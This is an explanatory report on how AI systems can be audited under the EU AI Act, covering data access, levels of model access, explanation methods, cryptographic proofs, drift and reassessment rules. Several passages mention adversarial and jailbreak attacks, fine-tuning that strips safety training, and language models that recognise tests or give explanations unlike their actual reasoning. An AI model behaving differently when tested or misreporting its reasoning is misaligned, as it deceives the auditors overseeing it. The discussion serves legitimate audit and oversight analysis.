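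Article 10(5) of the draft allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories where this was strictly necessary to monitor, detect and correct bias. They had to apply safeguards, such as limits on reuse and strong security. They also had to replace names with codes, or encrypt the data where full anonymisation would significantly interfere with the purpose. The adopted Act dropped monitoring from the permitted purposes and set six conditions:

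- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse technically and applies state-of-the-art security.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
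- The provider records why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The 2026 amendment deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a with the same six conditions. It also extended the permission to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, but does not require them to look for bias. The supermarket chain, for example, could now check its own use of the hiring program. According to recital 9, providers may rely on Article 4a while they prepare for the high-risk duties.

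Two of the conditions could obstruct an outside audit. Annex VII gives a notified body access to the data sets, but Article 4a bars access by "other parties" and makes no exception for auditors. A notified body that wanted to compare a face identification system's error rates by ethnicity might therefore be unable to see the ethnicity records. The provider could calculate the error rates and share the results, but the auditor would have to trust them. The deletion rule also means the records may no longer exist when the auditor arrives.

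The auditor would then have to rely on the provider's paperwork. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into questions for a provider, such as whether its logs record every access to sensitive data and whether an auditor can verify deletions. Standards may not settle the harder questions soon. In 2025 Davenport's group was not working on Article 10(5), partly because its members did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

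The data may also not exist, even if the law permits its use. Obermeyer and colleagues could use the race that patients had reported to the hospital, but an employer may never have asked applicants for theirs. If it asks now, some applicants will refuse, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

Some checks, such as changing the name on an application and comparing the scores, need no sensitive records. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses a tool that, without using data on ethnicity, looks for groups of similar people whom a system treats differently from others. An auditor can use it to decide which groups to investigate, but would still need some information about ethnicity to establish whether a group consists mainly of an ethnic minority.

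### Models whose training data nobody will show

All these checks require the provider to have the data. Suppose the company builds its hiring program on a general-purpose language model from another firm and simply instructs it to score applications. The supplier trained the model on a vast collection of text, which it may keep secret. If it does, neither the company nor its auditor can check the text for biased labels or sensitive records.

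It is unclear how far Article 10 applies here. Its quality criteria cover the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, which could include the supplier's data. But if development did not involve training a model, Article 10(6) of the adopted Act applies the criteria only to the testing data. A company that only wrote instructions for a finished model might argue that it did not train one.

Article 28 of the draft (25) dealt with companies that take over another provider's system, but did not require the original provider to help them. The adopted Act introduced a duty to cooperate, and the 2026 amendment specifies what it includes. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply:

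- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under Article 25(4), a supplier whose model becomes part of a high-risk system must also sign a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement sets out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

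Neither paragraph explicitly requires the supplier to hand over its training data. Article 53 of the adopted Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but an auditor cannot find duplicates or wrong labels in a summary. The company can still give the auditor its test data and any data it used to adapt the model. The auditor has to infer faults in the supplier's data from the system's behaviour, which may show that the system favours some applicants but not why.

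Leakage is particularly hard to rule out. In 22 of 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, the models were pre-trained on the same archive of tobacco documents that the test set came from, or on a collection derived from it. A language model's training data may also include any CV that was ever online. An auditor should therefore prefer to test with applications that employers received after the supplier finished training the model and that nobody has published.

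## What must an auditor be able to see inside the system?

Under point 4.5 of Annex VII in the draft, a notified body could ask for a system's source code. The adopted text replaced the code with the system's "training and trained models" and their relevant parameters, which the notified body can see only as a last resort. The Act does not explain what "training models" are, but the phrase may refer to versions saved during training.

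Most of the new wording comes from the European Parliament's Amendment 764 of June 2023, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In late 2023 the Council of the European Union listed access to source code among the topics negotiators had yet to settle. Market surveillance authorities can still request source code under Article 64(2) of the draft (Article 74(13) of the adopted Act), although the adopted version makes this a last resort too.

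### Why the source code says so little

If the applicant-ranking program uses the simple weighted formula, one of the weights determines whether it penalises career breaks. That weight is a number in a separate file, so an auditor with the source code but not that file could not tell whether the program penalises them.

The code that trains a system is more informative, because it shows what the developer told the system to aim for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, one of the feed's objectives gave "reactions", such as the angry-face emoji, five times the weight of a "like". Only in 2019 did Facebook's data scientists find that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had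 read the objective earlier could at least have asked the company to justify the weighting.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that Google lobbied the EU on this point in 2021. Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was right that code is a poor guide to learned behaviour, but that is also an argument for showing auditors the weights. The adopted Act lets auditors see the weights but removes the notified body's explicit right to see the training code. The notified body can still ask for "further evidence" under point 4.4.

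### Four levels of access

Researchers usually describe access by how far into the system the auditor can see. The table applies Casper and colleagues' terms to the shopping centre's face identification system.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The system's output for any input the auditor chooses | How often does it wrongly flag women over 70? |
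| Outputs with scores ("grey-box") | Also some internal figures, such as the similarity score behind each alarm | How would the error rates change with a different threshold? |
| Full model ("white-box") | All the weights and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain the system | Which small change to a banned person's image would make the system miss them? |
| Documents, data and staff ("outside-the-box") | Design records, source code, training data, the company's own test results, and its engineers' help | Did the company know about a high error rate, and why did it accept it? |

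An auditor can have the company's documents without the model, or the model without the documents.

For a very simple system, outputs with scores can give the auditor as much information as full access. If the hiring program uses the weighted formula with 20 inputs, the auditor can submit an artificial applicant whose first input is 1 and whose other inputs are 0, and the score will be the first weight. Doing this for each input reveals the whole formula in 20 queries, if the program accepts unrealistic applicants and does not round its scores.

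With a neural network, full access gives the auditor much more, mainly because it makes the gradient easy to calculate. The gradient shows how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the similarity score, so it identifies the changes most likely to fool the system. A grey image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 values, and an auditor who changed one pixel at a time would need 40,001 queries to estimate its gradient. With the weights, one calculation gives the exact gradient and takes about as much computing as a few ordinary runs. Some query methods need fewer attempts but are less precise. This matters for Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attacks.

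Full access also lets an auditor retrain a copy of the system to look for behaviour the developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This test is more relevant to a hiring program built on a general-purpose language model than to one trained only on job applications.

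Annex VII is weakest on access to staff. The provider must share "all necessary information" and admit the notified body to its premises, but no provision explicitly lets the notified body question the engineers. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office clearer powers over the systems it supervises. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system and explain it. During an inspection, it can also question staff and record their answers.

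### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough to audit it. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so it is easy to miss a rare failure, especially one that somebody planted on purpose. Queries also test the product only as a whole. If a hiring program consists of a language model and a filter that removes offensive comments, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is sound or the filter is hiding its faults. A provider that knows the test cases can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

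With full access, the auditor could look for the flaw more directly, for example by training a small program, called a probe, to guess each applicant's sex from the network's internal values. If well-designed probes do no better than chance, the network has probably discarded the information and is unlikely to be using it. If a probe succeeds, the network contains the information but may not be using it. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about checking whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics.

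Their evidence is strongest for deliberate attacks. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed language models of 2023, by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. This shows how useful it is to see inside a model, but also that an auditor limited to queries can sometimes work on a similar open model instead.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, and that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Because of underspecification, they say, an auditor cannot tell how the finished product will behave from its training data, training procedure and network design, but can find out by querying it. The auditor can also put the same queries to competing products without learning how each one works. Cen and Alur accept that an auditor cannot learn from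 queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

The two positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur set a minimum and Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more. How much more depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. An auditor can learn a lot about whether the hiring program favours men by testing it on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But the auditor would want the gradient to find out whether a banned shoplifter could fool the cameras with patterned glasses.

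A system can behave differently in a query audit than in practice. Volkswagen's cars did so during official tests, and some language models can now recognise when somebody is testing them. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results of a query audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

Annex VII does not guarantee even their minimum, since a notified body need not run the system if it finds the provider's tests convincing. It can access the model only after exhausting every other means of assessment, and a provider could dispute whether it has done so. But a notified body that remains unconvinced can refuse the certificate, which gives the provider a good reason to grant access voluntarily.

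### What explanation methods give an auditor

An auditor may also want to know why a system made a particular decision. Suppose the hiring program gives 3 points for each year of experience and 8 for a relevant degree, subtracts 5 for a career break, and invites everyone who scores at least 18. An applicant with four years' experience, a degree and a career break scores 12 + 8 − 5 = 15 and is not invited. Applicants have six years' experience on average, half have a degree and a fifth have had a career break, so the average score is 18 + 4 − 1 = 21.

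Feature attribution divides the gap between her score and the average among the inputs:

| Input | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 3 × (4 − 6) | −6 |
| Degree | 8 × (1 − 0.5) | +4 |
| Career break | −5 × (1 − 0.2) | −4 |
| Total | | −6 |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. One more year of experience would have raised her score to exactly 18. Without the career break, she would have scored 20. Both explanations are true, but only the second would alert an auditor to possible discrimination against women, and a provider could choose to report the first instead.

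These figures are exact because the formula is simple. A neural network has no single weight for career breaks, so an auditor has to estimate each input's contribution. A popular method called SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in different orders, and averages the effect of each. The result can be hard to interpret when inputs work together. If a program gave 12 points only to applicants with both a degree and a driving licence, SHAP would credit 6 points to each input when comparing such an applicant with one who had neither. Yet the applicant would lose all 12 points without the degree.

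The third approach is to build a simple substitute that imitates the system. LIME, another popular method, does this to explain a single decision. It makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, records the system's score for each and fits a simple formula to the scores. An auditor can also build one substitute for the whole system, but its errors may fall in the cases that matter most. If it matches 95 per cent of the system's decisions on 1,000 applicants, it gets 50 wrong, and all 50 could be applicants who had a career break.

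Bhaumik and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on a model whose real workings they could read. They used data on 1,338 American insurance customers to predict who would have claims above $6,000, based on age, body mass index and number of children. Both methods got the order and size of the inputs' contributions wrong, and occasionally reported that an input had lowered a prediction when it had raised it, or the reverse. This was one small data set, and age and body mass index were strongly correlated in it, which makes it hard for any method to separate their effects. But real applicants' age and experience are correlated too, and a network with thousands of inputs would not be easier to explain.

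Casper and colleagues report that many counterfactual methods that rely on queries fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Explanations and answers to an auditor's questions can also be deliberately misleading. An auditor should therefore test an explanation before relying on it, for example by removing the career break from several hundred applications and checking whether the scores rise.

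### Reading the network itself

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal calculations. If it succeeded completely, an auditor could read a network almost like conventional software. In 2024, Casper and colleagues saw this as a possible route to strong assurances, but noted that thorough analyses had covered only how networks perform simple tasks.

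Some tools give partial answers. Researchers have used probes and similar methods to study how image classifiers represent features related to fairness. Others have studied large language models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. Casper and colleagues say that methods for finding out what a model represents are imperfect and still being developed, and that analyzing larger networks thoroughly is an open challenge.

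These tools can suggest to an auditor where to look. If one of them indicated that a hiring program was using an applicant's nationality, the auditor could design a test to check. If the tool found no sign of this, that would be only weak evidence that the program was fair.

### The provider's objections

A provider has good reasons to limit access. A trained model is a file, and anyone who copies it has copied most of the product. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure even more valuable, since a competitor could learn from it how to build the next version. Full access is also a security risk because it is useful to attackers as well as auditors. A criminal with the weights of the face identification system could calculate which disguise would defeat it.

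An auditor's access can also compromise other people's privacy. The shopping centre's system comes with photographs of 500 people accused of theft, and its training data may include many thousands of other faces. Some models memorise parts of their training data, so sharing the weights can expose personal information even if the data stay with the provider.

Article 70 (78) of the European Commission's draft required notified bodies to protect trade secrets, "including source code". *High-risk AI transparency* (2025) uses the term "qualified transparency" for arrangements like this, in which an oversight body sees information under a duty of confidentiality. The duty reduces the risk of a leak but cannot remove it, especially if the same notified body assesses several competitors.

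Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have solved similar problems. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that penalise disclosure, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They add that AI developers regularly hire each other's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a competitor.

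### Letting auditors in safely

One remedy is for the provider to set up a secure room on its own premises, where the auditor can examine everything but cannot take anything away. This allows the most thorough examination, but it is expensive, and the provider may be able to watch which tests the auditor runs.

Another option is to let the auditor send analyses to the provider's computers, which run them on the real model and return only the results. The auditor might first develop the analyses on a mock model with invented data. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can use nearly every technique that needs the weights without receiving them. They also warn that some results reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so somebody would have to settle disputes about which requests are safe. The adopted version of Annex VII mentions this kind of remote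 access for data sets but not for models.

### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography offers a third remedy. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system for using such proofs in AI audits. Their example is a bank that has to show that its credit scores come from the model it declared, without revealing the model. It works in four steps:

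1. The bank publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.
2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, C(x, w) = y, where x is the public information, w the secret weights and y the score.
3. The bank runs the calculation and generates a proof that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and produce y.
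4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing w.

A second fingerprint covers a list of approved inputs, so the bank cannot substitute easier cases.

Scaramuzza and colleagues timed the proofs on a desktop-class Apple computer. For a small neural network with 7,800 parameters, generating a proof took about 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds. This was roughly 100,000 times slower than running the network. Image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters took about 7.8 seconds per proof, though the researchers ran each only once.

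At these speeds, proving the results of 3,000 test cases would take about 37 minutes for the small network and six and a half hours for an image classifier. That is fast enough for an audit but too slow for everyday use at the shopping centre, where proving the result for each of 20,000 daily visitors would take 43 hours. The company could prove a random sample instead, but the guarantee would cover only that sample.

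The larger limitation is that the proof shows only that a particular model produced a particular output. It does not show that the output was correct, that the model is fair or that the training data were sound. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested only proofs about a model's outputs, although they cite an earlier system, ZKAudit, that can prove some facts about training and data. A proof about outputs makes query results more trustworthy, because the provider cannot secretly answer with a different model, but the auditor learns nothing about the model's internals. The proof also applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, which can differ from the original by up to 0.1 per cent.

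The proof also doesn't show that customers get the audited model. A dishonest provider could keep generating proofs with the approved version and sell another. Secure hardware could help, because a chip with a protected area can report which program it is running. In the studies Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, a run on such hardware took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as an ordinary run, far less than a zero-knowledge proof. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the model and falsify the result. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest combining a proof about the approved model with a hardware check that the same model is in use.

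## Does an audit stay valid when the system or its surroundings change?

An audit describes one version of a system, tested at one time on one set of cases. The result can become outdated if the provider retrains the system, if the system keeps learning in use, if it is used with different people or in different conditions, or if a supplier changes a model it depends on. The Act requires a new assessment after some of these changes and relies on monitoring for the rest.

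Conventional software can also fail in new conditions. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, less than a minute after launch, because its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The code had not changed, but a number related to the new rocket's horizontal speed was too large for the space the code allotted to it. An engineer could have found this limit before launch by comparing the code with the planned flight path. A learned system also behaves the same way once the provider has frozen it, but no line of code shows where it stops being reliable.

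### Retraining and learning in use

Ema and colleagues note that providers regularly retrain AI systems after launch, and conclude that auditors also need to examine systems in operation. Suppose the company behind the applicant-ranking program retrains it on newer applications, and its accuracy on 1,000 test cases rises from 90 to 92 per cent. The new version might have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones, most of them about applicants with foreign degrees. The company has to repeat every test after retraining, whereas engineers can trace which tests to repeat when a programmer changes one rule in conventional software.

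Other systems adjust their own parameters while in use, for example by treating a user's correction as a new training example. People may then rely on the new behaviour before anyone can test it. If 50 hospitals use such a system, there may soon be 50 versions, and the certificate describes only the version they all started from.

### Feedback loops

A system's decisions can also shape the data it later learns from, which engineers call a feedback loop. Suppose 1,200 people apply to the supermarket chain each year, 200 of them with a career break, and the chain has time for 350 interviews. In the first year, recruiters choose whom to interview. The chain then trains a program on their choices and uses it to choose in the second year.

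| | Invited, no career break | Invited, career break |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, recruiters choose | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Year 2, program chooses | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |

In this simplified example, the program considers only career breaks. It gives applicants without one a score of 0.30 and the others 0.25, and the chain invites the 350 highest scorers. If the company retrains the program on the second year's data, the program learns that people with career breaks never get interviews. The gap between the groups grows from 5 to 35 percentage points, although the applicants are no different.

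A test on the second year's data would make the program look better, because the program would correctly predict the outcome for all 200 applicants with career breaks. In practice the gap would probably grow more slowly, since a real program uses many inputs and recruiters sometimes overrule it. The chain could weaken the loop by having recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, so that the company could train and test the program on those judgments.

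Article 15(3) (15(4)) requires providers to address feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a system that the provider retrains once a year.

### New people and conditions

Even if a system doesn't change, it can become less accurate because the mix of cases changes, or because the same facts no longer predict outcomes as they did. Engineers call these changes drift. After a recession, for example, a period of unemployment is weaker evidence that an applicant is unreliable.

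A system's alarms can become less trustworthy when the condition it detects becomes rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a hospital program detects 60 per cent of patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the program raises 42 correct alarms and 93 false ones, so 31 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 develop it, the program raises 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 11 per cent are correct.

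### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside check of such a program examined the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American software company Epic Systems sold to hundreds of hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) applied the model to past records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays.

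They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of all patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

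Much of the gap came from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis, so the study does not clearly show drift. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded alarms that came after clinicians had acted, since those were too late to help. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. An auditor who accepted Epic's definition could have confirmed its figures.

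Later studies give better evidence that results depend on the hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a formula with fixed coefficients. Yet *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the formula's scores in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Differences between the studies' methods probably explain part of this range.

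Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adapt to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version scored higher at all four, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At these thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

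Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alarms could also have made the model look more accurate. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alarm could prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect less likely, because sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels and all four sites had already been using alarms from the first version. They collected their data immediately after each site introduced the new version, so the results do not show how well that version performs years later.

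By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### A supplier's changes

A system can change even when its provider leaves its own program alone, because the general-purpose model behind it can change. If the hiring program sends applications over the internet to another firm's language model, that firm can update or withdraw the model. Conventional programs also depend on other companies' software, but a provider can often keep a copy of the old version, which it cannot do with a model that runs only on the supplier's computers. Article 25(4) of the adopted Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the supplier. That agreement could oblige the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available for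 a time, but the article does not specifically require either.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar problem in a hospital that connects systems from several companies. One system rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. Suppose the second system watches patients more closely if their rating is above 55. If the first company recalibrates its system and a patient's rating drops from 60 to 50, the second system stops watching that patient as closely. The new rating may be more accurate, but the second company chose its threshold based on the old ratings.

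### When the law requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4) of the draft, a provider had to assess a high-risk system again after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defined this as a change after sale that affected the system's compliance or altered its intended purpose. If a system continued to learn, changes that the provider had determined in advance and described in the technical documentation did not count as substantial modifications.

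The adopted Act kept this exception and added a broader one. Its definition of a substantial modification covers only changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", whether or not the system learns in use. The company behind the hiring program could therefore include in that assessment a plan to retrain the program monthly on the latest twelve months of applications. The company might commit to releasing a new version only if accuracy on fresh test cases stayed above 88 per cent and invitation rates for men and women differed by no more than 3 percentage points.

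This is a sensible way to handle routine updates, since an outside audit every month would be expensive and slow down corrections. But it also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice for the provider. A notified body can reject a vague plan, but under internal control the provider approves its own plan.

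If a change does require a new assessment, the provider may not have to repeat all of it. Schnurr points to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This works well for a machine with a new casing, but when a learned system is retrained, it is hard to identify any aspect of its behaviour that is certain to be unaffected.

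A customer can also trigger the rule, because under Article 28 (25) anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr published his paper in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the think tank CERRE published the paper, and they would benefit from clear and narrow rules. But many of the paper's examples are difficult under any reading of the Act.

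### How the rule applies

If the hiring company retrains its program every month within limits that it set and tested beforehand, it does not need a new assessment. Without such a plan, it needs one if retraining affects compliance, and it has to test each version to find out. Under the draft, even a careful plan might not have exempted the company, because the exception covered systems that continue to learn. *Recital 128* of the adopted Act describes these as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and a program that the company retrains by hand may not fit that description. If the supermarket chain retrained the program itself and the company had not planned for this, the chain could become the provider.

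The rule is weakest when another hospital buys a sepsis model. If the hospital uses the model unchanged and for its intended purpose, the certificate remains valid even if the model works badly there. The rule would apply if the provider adapted the model to the hospital's patients, unless the first assessment had covered such adaptation. A provider that adapts its model can therefore fall under the rule while one that sells it unchanged does not, although the adapted model may well be safer. The hospital can reduce the risk by testing the model on its own patients before using it, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

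Replacing the general-purpose model behind the hiring program is more likely to require a new assessment. Schnurr concludes that if the replacement significantly changes accuracy, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the replacement was anticipated in the first assessment. A provider can plan to switch models and specify the tests a new one must pass. But it cannot assess a model that does not yet exist, so a plan that allowed any future model would apply the exception very broadly.

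Some changes do not alter the model. A personnel department might use a setting the company provided to lower the score an applicant needs for an interview. This could affect groups differently, and Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. He thinks a new assessment is probably needed if a retailer starts using a recruitment program to judge its own employees for promotion and adds attendance records and video analysis, because this changes both the purpose and the system.

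### Monitoring, logs and incident reports

When a change does not trigger a new assessment, the main safeguard is that the provider must monitor the system in use under Article 61 (72). The adopted Act added a requirement to analyse, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could reveal the problem with the hospital's patient ratings.

Monitoring is easiest when the right answer is known soon afterward. A hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient had sepsis, but an employer may need a year to judge a new employee. In the meantime, the provider can check whether the mix of applicants is changing, which would be a reason to test the program again.

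Some of the evidence comes from the system's logs, which Article 12 requires to help identify risks and substantial modifications. The draft set no minimum period for keeping logs, but the adopted Act requires providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If an employer reviews new staff after a year, the log of the program's original recommendation may have been deleted.

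Article 62 of the draft also required providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. Article 73 of the adopted Act kept this as the general limit, but shortened it to ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, which have their own reporting system, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Under the 2026 amendment, providers send reports about systems that the AI Office supervises to that office, which passes them on to the national authority.

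Incident reports are better at revealing sudden failures than gradual ones. If a hiring program slowly becomes less fair, there may be no single event to report, and each rejected applicant sees only one decision.

The 2026 amendment also gave providers more freedom in planning their monitoring. The draft had required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, and the adopted Act had set a deadline of 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for listed uses. They argue that this lets providers fit the plan to their own organisation. A common template would have made it easier for authorities to compare providers and notice what a plan left out.

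### Systems already on the market

Many systems will not need a first assessment for years, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began. Under recital 39 of the amendment, the exemption covers a whole "type and model", not just the copies already sold. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in 2030.

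The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the adopted Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but a substantial modification is judged against what the provider planned in its first assessment, and an exempt system has never had one. The amendment does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant design change. A company that retrains its program every month could argue that only the weights have changed, not the design. An authority could reply that the weights determine how a learned system behaves.

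The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid improvements that might end it. The Act's monitoring duty does not cover exempt systems either, so a model that nobody has updated since 2027 could drift for years without the Act requiring its provider to check it. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and data protection, still apply.

### Continuous auditing

Vadlamani and colleagues propose auditing a system for as long as it is in use. The auditor would repeatedly use statistics to estimate the risk that the system is breaking a measurable limit. Notified bodies' periodic audits, by contrast, mainly check whether a company follows its procedures and may not include new tests of the system.

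In a simple version, the auditor of tumour software sets α, the highest acceptable share of missed tumours, at 8 per cent. The auditor then uses confirmed cases from hospitals to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share. The software meets the limit if the whole interval is below α and exceeds it if the whole interval is above α. If α falls inside the interval, the auditor needs more cases.

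Suppose the software misses 20 of 200 tumours in the first month. The miss rate is 10 per cent, but the interval runs from about 7 to 15 per cent, so the auditor cannot be sure that the software breaks the limit. If the same thing happens every month, the interval narrows to about 8.3 to 12 per cent after five months. The auditor can then be confident that the software breaks the limit, but it has already missed 100 of 1,000 tumours.

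Frequent checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. The auditor therefore needs a method that accounts for repeated checks. Vadlamani and colleagues also note that the right answers may arrive late or not at all, and that new cases may not resemble old ones. They mention Conformal Fairness, a method that can check for unfairness without assuming that the cases are independent and come from an unchanging population.

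Such an audit would demand more of providers than the Act does, since the Act does not require them to share their monitoring data continuously with an outside auditor. A provider would have to state its system's limits in measurable terms, give the auditor a steady supply of data from real use, and separate intended uses from misuse. It would also have to monitor the equipment around the model, because a fault can start outside the model. If a hospital laboratory renamed a blood test, for example, a sepsis model might stop receiving the results.

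The provider would also need a quick way to correct a system that breaks a limit. Vadlamani and colleagues expect the deadlines to be too short for full retraining, so they call for ways to turn audit results directly into model updates. Under the Act, an update that affects compliance could be a substantial modification. A provider that wanted to audit continuously would therefore have to include the likely corrections and their tests in its first assessment.

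## What would count as passing?

An auditor who has measured a system's errors still has to decide whether the system is good enough, and Article 15 of the draft requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 9(4) requires that the risks remaining after the provider's precautions be acceptable. The adopted Act kept both rules, the second as Article 9(5). Its Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not require it to set pass marks.

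A single limit on errors could not suit every use. Missing 5 per cent of tumours might be a good result for software that reads difficult scans, but a program that missed 5 per cent of urgent ambulance calls would be dangerous.

### Who decides

The provider first decides what counts as passing by choosing the measures and thresholds before testing. Under Article 15(2) of the draft (15(3) in the final Act), it must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. In an outside audit, the notified body then accepts or rejects the provider's choice. A market surveillance authority can disagree later, and a court may make the final decision.

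Harmonised standards were supposed to narrow this freedom. A standard for face identification could specify how to test a system, whose photographs to use and what rate of false alarms to allow. A provider that met the standard would get the legal presumption of compliance, and an auditor would have a figure to check against.

As a fallback, the Commission can write common specifications itself. Article 41 of the draft allowed this whenever standards were missing or insufficient, or to address specific concerns about safety or fundamental rights. The adopted Act allows it only if the Commission has first requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused, missed the deadline or produced something inadequate. It also requires that no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. A provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at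 least equivalent.

### The delayed standards

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN covers most other fields. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two associations missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Commission revised its request in June and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. They had already told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would continue into 2026.

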